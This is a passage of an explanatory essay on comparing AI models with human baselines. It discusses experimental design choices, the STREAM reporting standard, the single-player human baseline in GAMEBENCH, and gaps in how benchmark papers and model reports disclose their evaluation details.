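The researchers could halve the number of conditions by running a carefully chosen 8 of the 16. This would still measure each factor's average effect, provided that the way any two factors interact doesn't depend on a third. But if they found an interaction between two factors, they might not be able to tell whether it was between format and history or between instructions and practice. Since measuring such interactions is the main reason for the design, using fewer people in each of the 16 conditions would be a better way to save money.

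#### Conditions that people can't be given

Researchers can't switch off a person's reasoning or clear their memory as they can with a model. Time pressure and relays of participants only approximate these conditions, so they belong in separate experiments. Researchers also can't find people without years of experience of objects and space, and the reinforcement-learning agent can't read hints.

These empty cells limit what the researchers can conclude. The two-by-two test of old and new reasoning, for example, can show how much the language model depends on each, but not how it compares with people.

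Results from some of the conditions that people can be tested in also need careful interpretation. For example, low scores from people given a list of coordinates would show that the format is hard for them, not that they are bad at working out rules.

### Reporting the differences that remain

Even a careful experiment leaves some differences between players, and readers can allow for these only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that explicitly requires studies to disclose them. The standard covers tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, but much of it would suit any comparison with people.

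STREAM asks developers who use a human baseline to describe the participants and how they recruited them, report statistics on their performance, and explain how the human test differed from the AI test. Developers should also describe how they elicited the human performance, which would include matters such as instructions and incentives. Those without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a poor experiment can meet it if the developers fully describe its faults.

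One problem it addresses is unclear human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by K. Wei and colleagues, note that developers may claim a model scores "above human average" without making clear how expert those humans were. On a question about viruses, the average virologist would set a very different standard from the average member of the public.

#### A human baseline of one

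*GAMEBENCH* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on nine lesser-known board, card and social games and concluded that none of the tested models matched human performance. The human data came from one person, who had helped to create the benchmark and who brought in a friend for the word game Codenames.

The player had informal instructions to complete as many matches as they were willing to in the time available, and to skip two games of deception. The player was also one of the benchmark's designers and therefore not typical, since designing it would have given them unusual familiarity with the games and how the software ran them. With so few matches, luck could also have affected the results.

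The published figures are hard to reconcile. The human player has a rating in all nine games but no average score in four of them, including the two they were told to skip. According to the text, the player won every match except two in Codenames, but their average score in the strategy game Santorini is 0.43. Because the two sides' scores always add up to 1, the player's opponents must have scored higher on average.

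The researchers disclosed who the player was and how they collected the data, and they listed the "low-resolution human benchmark" as a limitation, so readers of the full paper can tell that "human performance" means the performance of one of the benchmark's designers. Nothing in the abstract, which far more people will read, indicates this.

#### How often the details are missing

Many reports disclose much less than Costarelli and colleagues did. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for questions about images. About half (51.5%) had no human evaluation, and another 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for people, and only one gave the screen resolution. Readers can't tell whether the studies were careless, though Kang and colleagues point out that missing details don't mean they were.

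Reports on new AI models have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three spring 2025 reports by leading AI developers with the STREAM standard. All three included several of the details the standard recommends, but they were inconsistent about many others, and a few appeared in none of them.

The problem also affects published AI results. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 of these results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The researchers collected the data automatically, so some of the missing settings may exist in places their software didn't read. When more than one organisation reported a result for the same measurement, the results differed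 by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Voudouris and colleagues give the number of children in the Animal-AI study as 52, while Mecattaf and colleagues, who reused the tasks, give it as 59. The larger number may include children whom the original researchers later excluded.

Describing differences, as STREAM requires, need not take much space. The grid-game researchers could publish their table of factors with the exact instructions, the time and action limits, and the number of people in each condition. They should also list the people they excluded and why, and mark the conditions they couldn't give to every player.
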